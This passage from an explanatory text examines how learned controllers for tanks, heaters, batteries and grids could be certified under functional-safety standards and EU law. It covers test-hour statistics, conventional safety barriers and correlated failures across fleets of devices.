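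A simpler solution is to give each heater a fixed share of 2 kW. This needs no messages and cannot overload the cable, but it wastes capacity. If only 400 homes need heat, the cable could supply them all at 3 kW, yet their filters would still limit them to 2 kW.

The heaters can also share the capacity by negotiation. The cable's operator broadcasts a number, and each heater runs that many kilowatts below its original power. After each round, the operator raises the number by half the average overload per heater. The total falls from 3 MW to 2.5 MW, then 2.25 MW, then 2.125 MW, approaching 2 MW. No computer has to collect every household's data, but the cable is overloaded during the first few rounds. If the operator corrects too strongly or uses old measurements, the total oscillates like the level in the tank with four valves.

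A combination of fixed shares and central control can cope with lost messages. Each heater has a guaranteed share of 2 kW, and the central filter lends out whatever the others aren't using. The loans expire after a minute, and a heater that has given up its share has to wait just as long before taking it back. The filter also has to reserve 2 kW for every heater it can't reach, or a few homes reconnecting could overload the cable again.

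## Can a learned controller be certified under existing safety standards?

A central filter for a thousand heaters is a conventional program, so its maker can have an independent assessor certify that it meets a published standard. The learned controllers inside the heaters are harder to certify. Under the standards in force at the end of 2026, a company can certify a barrier around a learned controller, but has no generally accepted way to certify the controller itself for a job that people's safety depends on.

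### What an assessor looks for

Software doesn't wear out as hardware does, so IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, controls design errors by setting out how engineers should write and check the program. Much of this process depends on traceability between requirements, code and tests. For the tank's safety system, one requirement might be "close the second inlet valve when the water reaches 3.6 m". An engineer can point to the line of code that compares the level with 3.6, and to the tests that try 3.59 and 3.61. The assessor can pick any line of code and ask which requirement it serves.

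Nobody can trace a requirement like the 3.6 m rule through a large trained network, because none of the network's internal numbers corresponds to that rule. TR 5469, a technical report from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, examines this problem and is reprinted in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It explains that the choice of training data takes the place of a written specification, so there are no individual statements to trace.

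Repairs are harder to check for the same reason. Suppose the tank's policy reacts badly to a sticking valve, and the water company retrains it with 500 more simulated examples. Retraining can change every number in the network, so the new policy may handle the sticking valve better but a fire engine worse. The company therefore has to repeat all its earlier tests. In conventional code, a repair might change ten lines, and engineers would retest those lines and whatever depends on them.

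Traceability catches code that departs from a requirement, but it doesn't catch a requirement that is wrong. In both 737 MAX crashes, MCAS did what its designers had specified. It is also hard to measure how much a careful development process lowers the failure rate. Assessors have always accepted part of the safety case for conventional software on trust, and with a learned controller they lose the main reason for that trust.

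### Three million hours

The obvious substitute is to test the controller for so long that nobody needs to know how it works. If dangerous failures occur at random at a rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−λ*T*). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million hours, the test has to be long enough that a controller with exactly that rate would have only a 5% chance of passing:

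e^(−*T* ÷ 1,000,000) = 0.05, so *T* = 1,000,000 × ln 20 ≈ 3 million hours

That is about 342 years of operation at one plant without a failure. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million hours. The target is the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2 for functions in constant use, so it isn't extreme. Aircraft designers usually aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, which would take 3 billion hours to show.

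A thousand plants could complete the test in 125 days. But the test hours have to be representative, and a test run between May and September would include no hard frost. If the controller fails only when pipes freeze, a summer test will miss the failure however many hours it accumulates. The count of test hours also restarts with each new version of the model.

Simulation is much faster. A hundred computers, each simulating the plant at 1,000 times normal speed, would finish in 30 hours. But the result applies to the simulator, which may leave out something that matters in the real plant. TR 5469 says physical tests can reveal cascade effects and the effect of hardware delays on feedback loops, both of which are hard to reproduce in simulation.

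### What the current documents offer

TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I with existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and no sufficient methods were known for Class III when the report came out. Deep-learning models are more likely to fall into Class II or III.

The report also classifies AI by how close it is to the safety function. At level A it works inside the safety system, and at level B it only helps engineers develop that system. At level C it is outside the safety system but can affect the safety function indirectly, and at level D it is separated well enough to have no effect. AI that continues to learn while in use is acceptable only at level D.

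ISO and IEC are turning all this advice into requirements in a successor, TS 22440, because existing general safety standards don't fully cover AI, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a German project page, and a British one from BSI. The successor was still unfinished in 2026. ISS's *ISO/IEC CD TS 22440-3*, a Serbian status page, lists the part with worked examples as a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April.

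That delay matters because the next edition of IEC 61508 relies on the successor. The 2010 edition, still in force, advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. The draft of the new edition, published as BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, applies to Class I software, and to Class II software only in combination with TS 22440. It excludes Class III software, although its integrity levels can still apply to the hardware that runs it. Voting closed on 13 November 2026, according to Genorma's catalogue entry *IEC 61508-1 ED3*, and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. Manufacturers could therefore be permitted to use Class II software before the rules for doing so are complete. Traceability will remain, since Genorma's *IEC 61508-3 ED3* describes a new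 table that applies it across the whole life of the software.

Carmakers have more documents to work with. ISO 26262 covers faults, and ISO 21448 covers dangers that arise without a fault, such as low sun blinding a working camera. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI, and its users have to define the conditions in which the AI can operate safely, show that the car stays within them, and justify the training data, according to Embedded Computing Design's *ISO 8800 Is Coming to Your Next Platform Program* (2026).

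In May 2026 the chip-design company Synopsys announced what it called the first product certificate under ISO/PAS 8800. Embedded Computing Design's *Synopsys Achieves First ISO/PAS 8800 Certification for AI-Driven Automotive Systems* (2026) describes the product, a hardware block that secures Ethernet traffic inside a car. The block helps AI systems exchange data on time, but it isn't a trained model, so its certificate provides little evidence that a trained model could be certified.

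The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been writing guidance specifically for machine learning. EASA (2026) distinguishes AI that assists people (Level 1), AI that acts under their oversight (Level 2) and AI that operates with little or no human intervention (Level 3). Its November 2025 draft rules cover Levels 1 and 2. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the agency plans a second proposal in 2026 to adapt these rules to particular parts of aviation. EASA still lists reinforcement learning and large language models among "emerging technologies", although these two kinds of learned controller matter most for pumps, batteries and grids.

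| Document | Subject | Status at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Electronic safety systems | 2010 edition in force, new edition expected in early 2027 |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI in and around safety functions | Published in 2024, advice only |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Requirements for the same subject | In development |
| ISO 21448 | Dangers without a fault, road vehicles | Published in 2022 |
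| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Published in 2024 as a "publicly available specification", a step below a full standard |
| UL 4600 | Safety arguments for autonomous products | Third edition published in 2023 |
| EASA concept paper | Machine learning in aviation | Issue 2 from March 2024, Issue 3 proposed in June 2026 |
| EASA draft rules | Trustworthy AI in aviation | Proposed in November 2025 |

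### Certifying the barrier

It is simpler to keep the learned controller out of the safety function and certify a conventional barrier around it. This places the controller at level C or D. Process plants already separate safety systems from ordinary control under IEC 61511, so replacing a PID loop with a neural network needn't change the safety system's design. In Google's data centres, a local control system similarly checks the learned controller's commands. For aircraft, the standards body ASTM has published F3269, a practice for containing complex software within a simpler monitor and backup.

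The barrier also makes the testing problem manageable. Suppose the target is again less than one accident in a million hours, and the barrier fails one time in a hundred. The controller then has to need the barrier less than once in 10,000 hours:

1 in 10,000 × 1 in 100 = 1 in 1,000,000

Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 hours instead of 3 million. Ten plants could accumulate those hours in a little over four months, though the data would not cover the other seasons. The calculation also assumes that the barrier is independent of the controller.

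The controller still matters after the barrier is certified, because it affects how often the barrier has to act. If a new version of the model triggers the barrier once a week, the same calculation gives an accident about every two years. The barrier hasn't changed, but it is being used more often than its designers planned for. TR 5469 gives AI that raises or lowers the number of demands on a safety system as an example of level C, so the company would have to count those demands after every update.

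The barrier route works only if a simple device can detect the danger. A float switch can detect an overfull tank, but no comparable device can detect that a child is about to step into the road, and the best available detector is probably another trained network. If stopping the machine is unsafe, the barrier also needs a backup controller that can keep it running.

### Producing evidence for the learned part

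For driver assistance and some uses in aviation, manufacturers therefore try to show that the learned part itself is safe. Carmakers do this under ISO/PAS 8800, and EASA's guidance takes the same approach. The evidence covers both how engineers built the controller and how it performs.

TR 5469 links that evidence to the hazard analysis through four questions about the data. For the company with 50,000 home batteries, the hazard is charging when the regional line is full. The engineers would first check whether the data include any evenings with a low price and a full line. They would then check whether there are enough of those evenings and whether they vary enough, with cold snaps and public holidays as well as ordinary weekdays. Finally, they would check that a tiny change in a reading doesn't change the command from "wait" to "charge at full power".

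These checks would catch a controller trained only on data in which low prices always meant spare capacity, but only if someone had listed that hazard. Training on good data may still not produce the intended behaviour, so the controller must also be tested. EASA also asks for evidence that the system performs well on new data, and for monitoring to detect any deterioration in service.

A safety case combines all this by breaking a claim such as "this car is acceptably safe on these streets" into smaller claims, each with an argument and evidence. UL 4600 sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product should address. Philip Koopman, who criticised Waymo's handling of the San Francisco blackout, led the work on its first draft. The standard doesn't prescribe particular tests or a pass mark. This flexibility suits learned controllers, because a maker can combine simulation, road tests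 and a conventional emergency brake in one argument, and an assessor can challenge its weakest part.

But a safety case can be persuasive and wrong. The one for Britain's Nimrod, a conventional patrol aircraft, missed a serious fire hazard, and 14 people died when a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006. An official review partly blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years.

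Assessors also have few established methods for turning AI test results into evidence, according to TÜV SÜD, a German testing company. TÜV SÜD has a commercial interest in saying so, because it was announcing a partnership to provide such evidence, but the state of the standards supports its claim. Its partner, QuantPi, calculates statistical limits on an AI system's behaviour without looking inside the system. If 3,000 representative tests produce no failures, the failure rate is below one in 1,000 with 95% confidence. That is useful for a component behind a barrier but far too weak for one that works alone.

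The barrier route looks much stronger for tanks, batteries and heaters, because cheap instruments can measure the dangerous quantity. Designers can also combine the two routes. EASA accepts that an AI tool may need no qualification if something else fully and independently verifies its output.

### Laws and dates

Standards are mostly voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them. The EU's AI Act is binding, and it classifies as high-risk any AI used as a safety component in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Its duties include documentation, robustness, human oversight, monitoring after sale and incident reporting (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026, *Resilience Meets Autonomy*), but fully automatic operation remains legal.

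These duties were to apply from August 2026, but an amendment in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI used as a safety component in products covered by certain other EU laws, they apply from 2 August 2028. For critical infrastructure, the maker assesses its own system without an outside assessor.

It is also unclear which controllers the Act covers. As adopted in 2024, its definition of a safety component includes anything whose failure endangers people or property, which could well include a learned controller that runs a city's pumps. But the preamble describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure but aren't needed for it to function, such as a water-pressure monitor. That description seems to exclude the pump controller, which the city needs. If courts follow the preamble, a company that puts a conventional barrier around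 a learned controller might have no high-risk AI, even if a bad command from that controller could start a cascade.

From 20 January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation will require an independent assessment of safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, and of machines that rely on such systems for a safety function. A network that stops learning before it leaves the factory may not count as self-evolving, but the wording is ambiguous.

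In December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies from several other countries published voluntary guidance on AI in operational technology. They advise operators to understand the risks of AI, decide whether they need it, test and govern it, keep people responsible, and include a way to fail safely. They also advise against letting large language models make safety decisions. This advice is close to the barrier route, but the guidance is mainly about security and doesn't set out a path to certification.

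### One battery or fifty thousand

Most of these rules assess one product, or one operator's system, at a time. A certificate based on one battery's failure rate therefore doesn't show whether 50,000 of them would fail separately or together. If each battery received one wrong command to charge per million hours, separate failures would add a harmless 5 kW of load about every 20 hours, while a shared failure would add 250 MW about once in 114 years.

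The standards don't forbid assessing many machines together. According to TR 5469, the equipment that a safety function protects can be a whole system, so a company could assess its entire fleet as one piece of equipment. But if ten companies share the line, no single applicant is responsible for the total. The AI Act calls for resilience to errors that arise from interaction with other systems, but it sets no limit on what many copies may do together.

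Product rules can address the combined effect of many devices, as grid connection rules already do. Under a 2016 EU regulation, even a 0.8 kW generator has to stay connected across a set range of frequencies and reduce its output when the frequency rises too high. The rule exists because there are millions of these generators, although a single one makes no difference to a continental grid. An assessor can test a generator for compliance on a bench by feeding it a false frequency, whether its software was hand-written or trained.

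Such rules can create a danger, as Germany's old 50.2 Hz threshold did. Rules can also come after the equipment is installed, as with American data centres, where NERC could only issue an alert asking grid companies to study the combined effect of sites already in service.

Connection rules also deal mainly with frequency and voltage. But copies of a learned controller may react together to a price, a weather forecast or a faulty update, so batteries that pass every frequency test can still all charge at the same moment. Britain's random delay for car chargers is an exception because it applies to any change in load, including one that follows a price, whatever software chose the charging time.
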